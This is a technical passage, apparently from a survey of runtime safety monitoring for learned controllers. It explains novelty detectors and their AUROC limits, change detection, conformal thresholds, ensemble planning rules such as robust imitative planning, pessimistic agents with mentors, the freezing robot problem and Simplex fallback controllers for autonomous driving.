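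An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, and the monitor's score is the variance of their outputs. Inside the recorded range, three lane-keepers would give nearly the same command, but at 2 m they might command 14, 20 and 26 cm, a standard deviation of about 5 cm. However, networks with the same training data and design can make the same mistake, and if all three revert to zero steering, the score is zero.

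A fourth method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. The score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the rebuilt input. This error is meant to be low only for familiar inputs, but a busy, familiar junction may be harder to rebuild than an empty road in an unfamiliar country.

All these scores can be used to assess a single moment. Change detection looks for a lasting shift in a sequence of scores or errors, so it can detect a change too small to notice in any one frame.

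### AUROC and false alarms

A detector's detection rate is the share of new inputs that raise an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that do. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both rates. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) as the probability that a randomly chosen new input is scored as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 50%. If higher scores mean stranger inputs, and three new inputs score 3, 5 and 9 while three familiar ones score 1, 2 and 4, the new input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about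 89%.

### New cities and new weather

*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) tested detectors for networks that predict where other road users will go. It used the Shifts data set, which contains recorded traffic from six places, including Moscow, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv. Training used 388,406 scenes. The 36,804 test scenes included two cities absent from training, as well as rain, sleet and snow. Each scene has five seconds of observed movement and five seconds to predict.

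A prediction error would be a natural warning sign, but the monitor can't compute it until the future arrives. De Vita and colleagues therefore froze the part of the network that encodes the scene and trained a new output stage to predict the second half of the observed movement from the first half. The monitor can check that prediction at once. Their score is the size of the gradient of the prediction loss L at the last layer:

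S = ‖∇_h L‖

Here h is the input to the last layer. The gradient measures how sharply the loss would change if h changed a little.

| Score | AUROC on Shifts |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | 50.0% |
| Prediction loss | 51.0% |
| Imitation network, ensemble of five | 52.1% |
| Same imitation network, one copy | 52.8% |
| Density of the training data in feature space | 56.8% |
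| Gradient of the prediction loss | 70.9% |

The loss and its gradient come from the same prediction, so the difference between 51.0% and 70.9% is surprising. A simple case suggests that the loss is high for scenes that are hard to predict, while the gradient is high when the network makes a confident but wrong prediction. Suppose the network predicts a position with a standard deviation σ and misses by e. Apart from a constant, the loss is e²/2σ² + ln σ, and its gradient with respect to the predicted position has size e/σ². If σ is 2 m and the network misses by 1 m, the loss is 0.8 and the gradient is 0.25. If σ is 0.1 m and it misses by 0.2 m, the loss is only −0.3 but the gradient is 20.

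The gradient score behaved differently on Argoverse, another set of recorded traffic. De Vita and colleagues removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data and tested whether the score could detect them. It reached between 70% and 79%, but unfamiliar movements often had smaller gradients than familiar ones. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training on the reduced data had not converged. An engineer who did not know in advance whether unfamiliar movements would raise or lower the score could set the alarm to go off for familiar movements instead.

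The score was also tested in a driving simulator, on 1,000 safe runs and 1,000 that ended in a collision. One second before impact, its AUROC was 96.1% at a junction, compared with 64.3% for an autoencoder. On a motorway merge, both reached 99.9%. The score takes only three to four milliseconds to compute, but one second is too short to stop a car travelling at 100 km/h.

### Adding up evidence over time

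Guo and Su (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, monitor the errors of a prediction network as a car drives. Their method builds on CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a standard procedure that adds up evidence of a change:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln[g(ε_t)/f(ε_t)])

Here ε_t is the error at step t, and f and g are the probability densities of the error before and after the change. An error more likely under g than under f raises S_t, and one more likely under f lowers it, though never below zero. The alarm sounds when S_t reaches a threshold b.

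For example, suppose the errors, in standard units, follow a bell curve centred on 0 before the change and on 1 after it. Each step then adds ε_t − 0.5. With a threshold of 5, a single error of 3 raises no alarm because it adds only 2.5, but ten unremarkable errors of 1 in a row add a total of 5 and do raise it.

In ordinary driving, Guo and Su found two groups of errors, low and high. High errors made up 6% to 42% of the total, depending on the data and the prediction network. A high error is normal in city traffic but suspicious on an empty motorway. Their version estimates which group the current error belongs to and adjusts f and the threshold to match. In simulations where errors stayed in each group for a while, this cut the average delay from 18.7 steps to 11.2. When the group never changed, the delay fell only from 12.3 steps to 11.8.

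Recorded trajectories were altered to cause errors in the prediction network, while keeping the movements physically possible, so that each change had a known starting time. The delay in detecting a change depended on how much the designer knew about the errors to expect.

| Knowledge of errors after the change | Delay | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 8.2 steps | 95% |
| Approximate mean and variance | 9.1 steps | 93% |
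| Only a minimum size of shift | 12.4 steps | 89.5% |

The last row is closest to a truly new situation, for which nobody has error data. At ten steps a second, the delay of 12.4 steps lasts 1.2 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 34 m. At two steps a second, the car would travel 172 m. On a real road the delay is longer, because a forecast's error can't be fully measured until the period it covers has ended.

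In change detection, the false-alarm rate is defined differently, as one divided by the average number of steps before a false alarm. It stayed near 0.035 in all three cases, or about one false alarm every 29 steps. In the simulations with an 11.2-step delay, there was about one false alarm every 2,200 steps. At ten steps a second, that is still about one every four minutes.

### Setting a threshold

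AUROC covers all thresholds at once, but a monitor in use needs a single one. Conformal calibration chooses it from data:

1. Run the controller n times in familiar conditions. These runs must play no part in training the detector. Record the highest score in each.
2. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate per run, α.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

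With 99 runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. A new run of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of landing in the top five and raising a false alarm. This holds regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is, but a 5% limit requires at least 19 runs.

The argument also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new run was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of old ones. This no longer holds when conditions change. If snow adds 2 points to every score, all runs that would have scored within 2 points of the threshold now set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate could be 10% or 60%, depending on how many such runs there are. The guarantee doesn't cover missed alarms either, so even a monitor that outputs random numbers satisfies it.

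How much the loss of the guarantee matters depends on the monitor's purpose. If the monitor is meant to detect novelty, an alarm in unfamiliar snow is correct, so the guarantee about familiar conditions is still useful. If it is meant to predict failure, an alarm during a successful drive through snow is false, and the calibration doesn't limit how often such false alarms occur.

### Most alarms are false when novelty is rare

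Suppose one decision in 10,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of these with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its AUROC would probably be above that of any driving detector tested on Shifts. In a million decisions, 100 are novel and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises about 9,999 false alarms among the 999,900 familiar decisions. The share of alarms that are right is therefore

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

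At ten decisions a second, the system raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common novelty is. Guo and Su also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over different detection rates. With one prediction network, their detector scored 93% on AUROC but only 11% on this measure. Standard CUSUM scored 87% and 5%. The simulator test by De Vita and colleagues had as many collisions as safe runs, so an operator cannot infer from its AUROC of 96.1% what share of alarms would be correct in use.

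Combining evidence over time can help because real novelty usually lasts longer than one frame. Requiring three alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays detection by two steps, or about 6 m of travel at 100 km/h. False alarms are rarely independent, since an odd shadow that triggers the detector in one frame is likely to trigger it in the next. The reduction is therefore usually smaller than the drop from 1% to one in a million that independent false alarms would give.

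### Can novelty detection be learned at all?

A detector must learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs using only familiar ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when this is possible. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grow, the detector's error approaches the lowest that its type of detector could achieve, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. They proved that without restrictions on the unfamiliar inputs, detection is not learnable by any type of detector that can place the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in more than one position.

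One obstacle to detection is that familiar and unfamiliar situations can produce the same reading. The lane-keeper's offset is 0 both on an ordinary road and beside roadworks that have shifted the lane, so no detector can distinguish the two from the offset alone. The best rule is to accept a reading of 0 if ordinary roads cause it more often than roadworks do, and otherwise to reject it. Recordings without roadworks can't show which cause is more common.

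Detection can be impossible even when the new inputs don't overlap with the training inputs. The offsets the expert recorded always have gaps between them, and the new inputs might all fall in one gap. A detector that accepts inputs in the gaps will miss the new ones, while a detector that rejects them will raise false alarms on ordinary driving. Fang and colleagues proved this for detectors of limited complexity. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) removes that limit and shows that detection can still be impossible even if the amount of data needed is allowed to vary from case to case.

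They also proved that detection is learnable if new inputs always lie at least some known distance from familiar ones. Suppose every new offset in the toy example is more than 0.2 m outside the familiar range. The detector can then accept everything within 0.2 m of a recording and reject the rest. Five recordings, one in each 20 cm of the 1 m range, are enough for it to do this without error. Detection is also learnable if the two kinds of input don't overlap and the probability density of either one changes smoothly, which rules out narrow gaps full of new inputs.

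These assumptions are plausible for some kinds of novelty. Fang and colleagues say that detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the training images. But we can't tell from the training data whether future novel inputs will differ that clearly. The amount of data required also grows quickly with the number of inputs, for the same reason that training can't cover every combination of driving conditions. The theorems therefore rule out a detector that works for every kind of novelty, but not a good detector for snow or foreign road signs.

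### Novelty is not failure

A perfect novelty detector could still be a poor safety monitor. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should instead look for inputs outside the model's scope, which they define as

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) the correct one. A lane-keeper that happens to extrapolate correctly at 2 m is within its scope there, although the input is new. One that learned the wrong sign near the centre is outside its scope on the most familiar stretch of road. The inertia problem is another familiar-looking failure, since a car waiting at a traffic light is an ordinary sight.

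To measure the difference, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector with the true labels. They tested it in 54 scenarios, combining two image classifiers with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed objects of unknown classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most scenarios, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images differed in brightness, blur or pixelation, or when an attacker had altered them. It also rejected many correct answers. At one level of added brightness, a classifier was still right 80% of the time, so rejecting every brightened image would discard four correct answers for each wrong one.

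Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common detectors don't measure novelty. Uncertainty can be high for a familiar but ambiguous image and low for an unfamiliar one, and detectors based on distance in feature space make similar errors. Larger models, more data and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty do not remove the mismatch. It matters less for safety monitoring than for novelty detection, because a network that is uncertain about a familiar image may well be wrong, and an alarm would be useful.

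Detecting novelty is useful even when the controller's answer is right. Hodge and colleagues point out that a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, rests on assumptions about where the system will operate. Outside those conditions, the test results are no longer evidence that the controller is safe, even if it happens to be driving well. A record of such occasions would also show developers what data to collect, so a harmless new input is worth logging even though it may not justify braking.

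### Predicting failure instead

Work on aircraft landing has moved towards monitoring for errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats novelty as at best a rough proxy for errors. One alternative it describes is a monitor that looks for implausible outputs, such as an object that has the wrong size, changes its label or vanishes between frames. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the internal features behind the network's output are present, as they normally would be. If the network reports a runway position with confidence but the features it uses to locate runways are missing, the monitor discards the answer.

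A monitor can also learn from examples of failure. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that takes the last-layer features of a vision-language-action model (VLA) and outputs a failure score. Its training data are complete robot runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark the moment when a run went wrong. In one version, the score is a running total

s_t = Σ_{τ≤t} σ(g(e_τ))

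where e_τ is the feature vector at step τ, g is the small network and σ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. The idea came from plots of a VLA's features, which moved into the same region during failures on different tasks, for example after the robot dropped a pot.

The experimenters trained the predictor on some tasks and tested it on others. The table gives average AUROC in simulation.

| Score | Tasks in the predictor's training | New tasks |
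|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 55.8% | 61.6% |
| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Feature distance | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Learned failure predictor | 81.4% | 78.0% |

The confidence figures cover only two of the four test settings, because the models in the others don't output probabilities. Most of the predictor's four-point lead over feature distance on new tasks comes from one setting with a single new task for each type of robot. In another setting, feature distance did better, at 84.6% against 80.4%. But the predictor adds less than a millisecond, while sampling ten actions made the models 1.5 to 2.2 times slower.

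Some alarms may have come before human annotators judged that a run was failing. In the examples from a real robot, the alarms came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper. An arm can often stop and try again at that point, but a car that has left its lane has fewer options. Failures are also harder to collect on the road. The experimenters recorded 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks on the real robot, but most driving failures would have to come from a simulator.

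A failure predictor is itself a frozen network with a limited range of training data, so new conditions can mislead it too. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of predictor with clutter, new objects, changed lighting and reworded instructions. It then added runs altered with distracting objects or paraphrased instructions to both the predictor's training and its conformal calibration. This raised the paper's measure of area under the ROC curve in all four settings, for example from 0.59 to 0.80 for OpenVLA in simulation and from 0.55 to 0.67 for a VLA called π0-FAST on a real robot. The area was computed from a limited set of calibrated thresholds, so these figures are not comparable with the AUROC values above, and 0.5 does not mean chance.

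They also report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. On the real robot with the π0 model, the altered runs raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54, but failures were so common that raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73. With π0-FAST, the improved predictor scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for constant alarms. Rajaprakash and colleagues say that performance may still fall when a robot meets changes unlike those they added, and that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary shifts.

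## How should a controller choose an action when it is unsure and cannot wait?

After a monitor raises an alarm, the controller still has to choose what the car does next. Suppose engineers have trained three networks on the same recordings, and all three match the expert equally well on those recordings. In an unfamiliar scene, two of them give a high score to keeping the car's speed and one gives it a very low score. More data might show which is right, but the car has to send its next command within a tenth of a second, so the controller needs a rule that turns conflicting scores into one action.

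### Average score or worst score

Suppose the networks score two plans as follows, with higher scores for better plans.

| Plan | Network A | Network B | Network C | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10 | 9 | −5 | 4.7 | −5 |
| Slow down | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 3 |

A controller that goes by the average keeps its speed, and one that goes by the worst score slows down.

Averaging is the better rule if each network's weight equals the probability that it is right and the scores reflect how good or bad the outcomes would be. Averaging would also favour slowing down if C scored keeping speed at −9 instead of −5. With the original scores, it would favour slowing down if C had more than a 41% chance of being right and A and B shared the rest equally. But nobody knows this chance, and each network has a weight of one third only because the engineers trained three.

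The worst-case rule needs no weights, but it uses only the lowest score each plan receives from any network. If engineers added a faulty fourth network that scored every plan at −10, both plans would have the same lowest score and the rule would rank them equally. The averages would fall, but their order would stay the same.

Some rules lie in between. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the lowest scores. If it uses the two lowest for each plan, keeping speed gets 2 and slowing down gets 3.5. Another rule subtracts the standard deviation from the average, which gives −2.2 for keeping speed and 3.2 for slowing down. Both rules favour slowing down here.

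None of these rules helps if all the networks miss the same danger. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) warns that an ensemble trained to predict the next sensor readings may agree even when another vehicle is hidden from view.

### Robust imitative planning

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built both rules into a driving controller and compared them. Their method, robust imitative planning (RIP), works like this:

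1. Train several networks, each on a different random sample of the expert's recordings. Network k outputs q_k(y|x), the probability density that an expert in scene x would follow plan y, where a plan is a sequence of future positions.
2. Score a plan by the logarithm of each network's density, and combine the scores by taking their average or their minimum.
3. Add a term that rises as the end of the plan gets closer to the goal.
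4. Search for the plan with the highest total, pass it to a simple controller that steers and brakes, and repeat with the next observation.

With the worst-case rule, the chosen plan is

y* = argmax_y [ min_k log q_k(y|x) + log p(G|y) ]

where p(G|y) is the goal term. The scores measure how likely an expert would be to drive that way. They do not measure danger directly, so "worst case" means the least expert-like rating, and not the worst crash.

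Averaging logarithms is already fairly pessimistic. Suppose three networks give one plan probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001, and give another plan 0.3 each. The ordinary averages are 0.6 and 0.3, which favour the first plan. But averaging the logarithms ranks the plans by their geometric means, which are 0.04 and 0.3, and so favours the second. A single very low probability can therefore rule out a plan under either of RIP's rules.

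The paper illustrates the method with three networks and three plans, two of which end in a crash. Two of the networks each give their highest score to a different crashing plan, but the safe plan has the highest minimum score across the networks, 0.3. It also has the highest average, so the example supports combining networks but doesn't show that pessimism is better than averaging.

### The CARNOVEL tests

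To test RIP in unfamiliar scenes, Filos and colleagues created CARNOVEL, a benchmark in the driving simulator CARLA. The training recordings showed the expert, CARLA's own autopilot, driving in one simulated town. The 27 test scenes covered situations missing from those recordings: turns at unusual angles, a busy town, hills and roundabouts. Each scene was run ten times, and a run succeeded only if the car reached its destination without a collision or a traffic violation.

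The comparison included a behaviour-cloned network that also receives route commands such as "turn left", a camera-based network trained to copy a "teacher" with access to the simulator's true state, and the teacher itself. The most informative comparison is with the single-network version of RIP, introduced in an earlier paper, because it differs from full RIP mainly in having no ensemble.

| Controller | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
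|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned network with route commands | 65.7% | 5.5% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Camera network that copied the teacher | 0.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 8.0% |
| Teacher with the true state | 2.9% | 65.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Single network | 74.3% | 47.1% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Ensemble, best score | 68.6% | 50.9% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3% | 64.5% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87.1% | 62.7% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

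Across all 270 runs, averaging succeeded in 188 and the worst-case rule in 186, compared with about 142 for the single network. The ensemble clearly helped, but the choice between average and worst case made almost no difference to the total. The worst-case rule succeeded in two more of the 50 roundabout runs, while averaging did better on hills, with 39 successes out of 40 against 35. The worst-case rule had fewer infractions per kilometre everywhere except on hills, though the error bars overlap. Rating each plan by its highest score from any network did no better overall than using one network.

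RIP still failed in more than half the runs on roundabouts. In the busy town, the teacher beat averaging by one run, and only because it had information a real car would not have. Filos and colleagues also assumed that the car always knows its exact position and has a navigation system that supplies its goals.

Another version of the search was limited to 64 typical plans from the recordings. It ran 20 times faster and did no worse in familiar scenes, but was not useful in unfamiliar ones. A road with a new shape may need a path that no expert drove in training.

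On real traffic recordings from Boston, the worst-case rule's plan was on average 3.29 m from the path the car took, compared with 3.39 m for averaging and 3.64 m for the single network. The ranking was the same in Singapore. But Filos and colleagues could not choose the test scenes, so they don't know how unfamiliar the scenes were.

### Asking an expert

Sometimes every plan has a poor score. A variant called AdaRIP measures how much the networks disagree about the chosen plan and hands control to an expert if the disagreement exceeds a threshold. It then uses the expert's driving to update the networks. On the hardest task of each type, success generally improved after one to three of these demonstrations.

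The expert in these tests was again CARLA's autopilot, which responds immediately, which a human could not do. AdaRIP also changes its weights during use, so it is no longer a frozen controller. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that learning a new scene can make the networks forget old ones. A frozen version could still use the threshold to hand over control, but it would not learn from the expert's help.

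### Later work on choosing between plans

*Shifts* (2021), which introduced the traffic data set of the same name, used versions of RIP to predict the paths of other vehicles. With five behaviour-cloned networks, the average error in unfamiliar places and weather was about 1.30 m both with averaging and with a rule that subtracted one standard deviation. This suggests that pessimism makes little difference to ordinary accuracy. It is a weak test of pessimism, though, because a forecasting error counts the same whether or not it would have caused a crash.

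*Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022) used CARNOVEL to compare a newer planner with RIP. *Mimir* (2025) points out that training several models greatly increases the resources needed to deploy an ensemble planner, and other researchers have looked for ways to compare plans with fewer resources. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) drew 128 candidate plans from one diffusion model. A simple safety rule based on those plans raised the driving score on a simulated benchmark by only 1.7%, and all 128 plans may share any mistake the model has learned.

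*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) chooses actions by CVaR, a rule between average and worst case, but applies it to possible outcomes instead of to models. An action that usually goes well but occasionally ends very badly therefore gets a low score, even if all the networks predict the same odds.

### Steering towards the familiar

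RIP still relies on networks trained on the old data. *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) considers emergencies in which no such network is reliable. Its method tries to bring the car back to a familiar view, measuring familiarity by an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

In their simulator, the camera delivers 20 images a second. The monitor fits a curve to the last 15 errors and extends it seven images ahead. If the last three predicted errors exceed a threshold, the emergency method takes over for 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds. At each step it does the following:

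1. Measure how fast the reconstruction error rose or fell after the last action.
2. Update a statistical model of how braking, throttle and steering affect that rate, giving less weight to older measurements.
3. Choose the next action by its predicted effect on the error. Early on, the method also favours actions it knows little about, but this preference disappears after about five steps.

It uses the rate of change because the error may rise whatever the car does. If a crash is otherwise unavoidable, hard braking at least slows the rise.

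In the tests, a car whose autoencoder was trained only on obstacle-free roads faced nine stationary obstacles, including cars, a motorcycle and a vending machine. At about 20 km/h, it avoided the obstacle in 71% of runs, compared with 24% when it acted randomly and none when it did nothing. At 30 km/h, with the response triggered by hand, it avoided the obstacle in 69% of runs, compared with 25% for random actions.

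These tests did not compare the method with braking as hard as possible. The monitor detected the obstacle about 8 m away on average. A car braking at 7 m/s², which is realistic on dry tarmac, stops from 20 km/h in about 2.2 m, so full braking would probably have beaten the method. Maguire and colleagues say they wanted a method that works without knowing what the obstacle is, rather than the best obstacle-avoidance system. For that purpose, the advantage over random actions is meaningful.

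The weaker point is the assumption that familiar situations are safe. In some runs, the error dropped sharply because the car turned towards the next lane and the obstacle left the camera's view. That happened to be a good move, but the error would also fall if the car turned into a familiar-looking lane just before a lorry arrived. When roadworks shifted the toy lane-keeper's lane, a rule that seeks familiarity would have steered the car back to the centre of the old lane.

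Escaping danger can also require an unfamiliar move, such as driving onto a grass verge. Ordinary dangers may not trigger the method. The parked cars in the tests produced large errors because the autoencoder's training images contained no obstacles. An autoencoder trained on real traffic would probably reconstruct a parked car well, even one directly ahead.

### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proved what a worst-case rule can guarantee under ideal conditions. Their agent considers many possible models of the world and gives each a probability, which it updates after every observation. It takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β, and follows the policy

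π = argmax_π min_{ν ∈ M_β} V_ν(π)

where M_β is that set of models and V_ν(π) is the expected future reward of policy π if model ν is correct.

β controls how pessimistic the agent is. Suppose A, B and C from the first table have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. With β = 0.85, A and B are enough, so the worst score is 9 for keeping speed and 4 for slowing down, and the agent keeps its speed. With β = 0.95, the set also includes C, and the agent slows down.

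The agent can also let a mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe, choose the action. It defers to the mentor if even its best plan has zero value under some model in the set. It may also defer if the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward. Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of deferring approaches zero.

The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, for example driving into floodwater. For each possible world there is a twin that is identical until E first happens, after which the reward is zero forever. Nothing the agent has experienced can distinguish the real world from its twin, so the twin never loses probability relative to the real world. If β is high enough, the twin stays in the set, where driving into floodwater is worth nothing. The agent then does something else or defers. The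 probability that it never causes E for the first time on its own is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c·w)

where w is the initial probability of the true world and c is the twin's initial probability divided by w. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

The required β can be very close to 1. If w is 1% and c is 0.1, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter note that a long period under the mentor's control can raise w before the agent starts to act. The argument also covers harmless events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would avoid crossing a new bridge for the first time, or defer to the mentor, just as it would when facing its first flood.

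The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, a condition that no driving ensemble is known to meet. In general, the agent also needs far more computation than any real computer could do, and the performance results hold only in the long run. The agent keeps updating its beliefs, so a frozen controller could copy it only by storing those beliefs in memory.

Later theory does not need a list of possible worlds. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because one irreparable mistake is enough to cause it. A 99.99% chance at each step leaves about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps. They assume that an action that was safe for one input is probably safe for similar ones. They prove that even with this assumption, an agent must in general either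 keep asking a mentor for help or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case.

A controller can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For this case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose rate of asking and total extra risk relative to the mentor's both approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic idea, which is that the controller acts alone when the situation is close to one the mentor has already dealt with and otherwise asks. A controller that could not store the mentor's answers would have to keep asking.

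Both theories let the mentor choose within the same time step. A remote person is too slow for that, so a moving car's mentor would have to be something on board that can respond immediately.

### When caution stops the robot

A worst-case rule can prevent a robot from moving at all. Suppose a car is waiting to join a busy road. Three networks score pulling out gently at 8, 7 and −2, pulling out briskly at 7, −3 and 8, and waiting at 0 each. Both ways of pulling out average at least 4, but each has a worst score below zero, so the car waits under the worst-case rule. If the traffic stays the same, the car will keep waiting.

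If a controller judges each plan by the lowest score any network in its ensemble gives it, adding networks can make it more likely to underrate a safe plan. If each of ten networks wrongly gives a safe plan a very low score 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one will do so about 40% of the time. With 100 networks, the figure is over 99%. Real networks tend to make the same mistakes, so the increase would be smaller, but adding a network can lower the minimum score and never raise it.

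Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Frozone* (2020) defines it as a situation in which the collision-avoidance system calculates that every possible velocity may lead to a collision. The robot then stops or moves back and forth indefinitely. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes the problem to overly cautious predictions that together block every path. For example, three people, each half a metre wide, leave 4.5 m free on a 6 m pavement. If the planner allows for each of them to step 75 cm to either side, the space it reserves for them can cover all 6 m.

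A planner that ignores how people make room for one another may find no gap in a crowd, even if it knows where everyone intends to walk. *L2B* (2020) describes a robot that can address pedestrians to clear a path, while *Frozone* steers away early from people who might block the robot. It is unclear how well such methods work in crowds denser than those in training. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations don't report the simulated density or test higher densities.

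Pessimism can also lower a robot's performance without stopping it from acting. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study in which Gaskett found that always planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

Slowing down is not always the cautious choice. In *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning*, Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and Michiardi (2022) simulated a left turn across oncoming traffic in which some drivers slow down for the car and others do not. They trained one policy to cross quickly and a second to cross at clearly different speeds. During the turn, a planner simulates both policies with the kinds of driver that fit the speeds observed so far, and picks the policy with fewer collisions. They report much safer driving with little loss of performance.

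They also criticise fallbacks that don't respond to what happens after they start, citing Filos and colleagues as an example. That seems unfair to RIP, which makes a new plan at every step, but the criticism applies to a fixed command to brake. Suppose the turning car is in the path of oncoming traffic, moving at 4 m/s, and needs another 10 m to get clear. An oncoming car 40 m away at 50 km/h will arrive in 2.9 seconds. If the turning car brakes at 4 m/s², it stops after 2 m, still in the way. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it is clear in 1.7 seconds. A controller that compared the worst-case outcomes would accelerate, since the other driver might not slow down. If it instead treated the lowest speed as the safest, it would stop in the other car's path.

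## What takes over when the learned controller is not trusted, and what is a minimal-risk manoeuvre?

When a monitor rejects the learned controller's proposed action, a simpler controller usually takes over. If the trip cannot continue, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, the braking and steering that bring it to a stable stop. Stopping from motorway speed takes several seconds and more than 100 m, and the car must keep track of the road and the other vehicles throughout. Many fallbacks do this with the same perception system as the learned controller, so they protect much better against bad decisions than against objects the perception system missed.

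### A simple controller beside a complex one

The Simplex architecture is a long-established way to use a controller that engineers cannot fully trust. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

- A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine but comes with no guarantee of safety.
- A safe controller, kept simple, handles situations that could become dangerous.
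- A safety monitor decides which of the two is in control.

The switching rule is difficult to design, and engineers have to design it afresh for each machine. The monitor must switch while the safe controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose the lane-keeper's car can be up to 85 cm off-centre before a wheel crosses the line. The toy car has no momentum, so the monitor can accept any command that leaves it within 85 cm. If a real car is drifting outwards at 0.5 m/s and the safe controller can slow the drift by 1 m/s every second, the car moves another 12.5 cm outwards before the drift stops. The monitor therefore has to switch at 72.5 cm or earlier.

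Reachability analysis does this calculation for more complicated cases. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the monitor on a small autonomous car computes the car's reachable set, which contains every position the car could get to within a short time. The monitor switches to the safe controller if this set overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set.

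The safe controller can be very simple if one response nearly always works. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safe controller is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. This works because the sky above an aircraft is usually empty, whereas no direction around a car is as reliably clear.

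Engineers traditionally prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation, so the backup can itself be a neural network. In a case study on groups of F-16 aircraft, neural networks provably prevented collisions even though they occasionally output unsafe commands.

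In the traditional design, the safe controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a way to switch back to the learned controller, and retrained the network after its mistakes. A frozen controller could use the switching but not the retraining.

The switching rule works only if the monitor has roughly accurate estimates of the machine's position and speed. If it estimates that a car is 20 cm off-centre when the car is actually 80 cm off, it will switch too late, however good the safe controller is.

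### Rule checks on a learned planner

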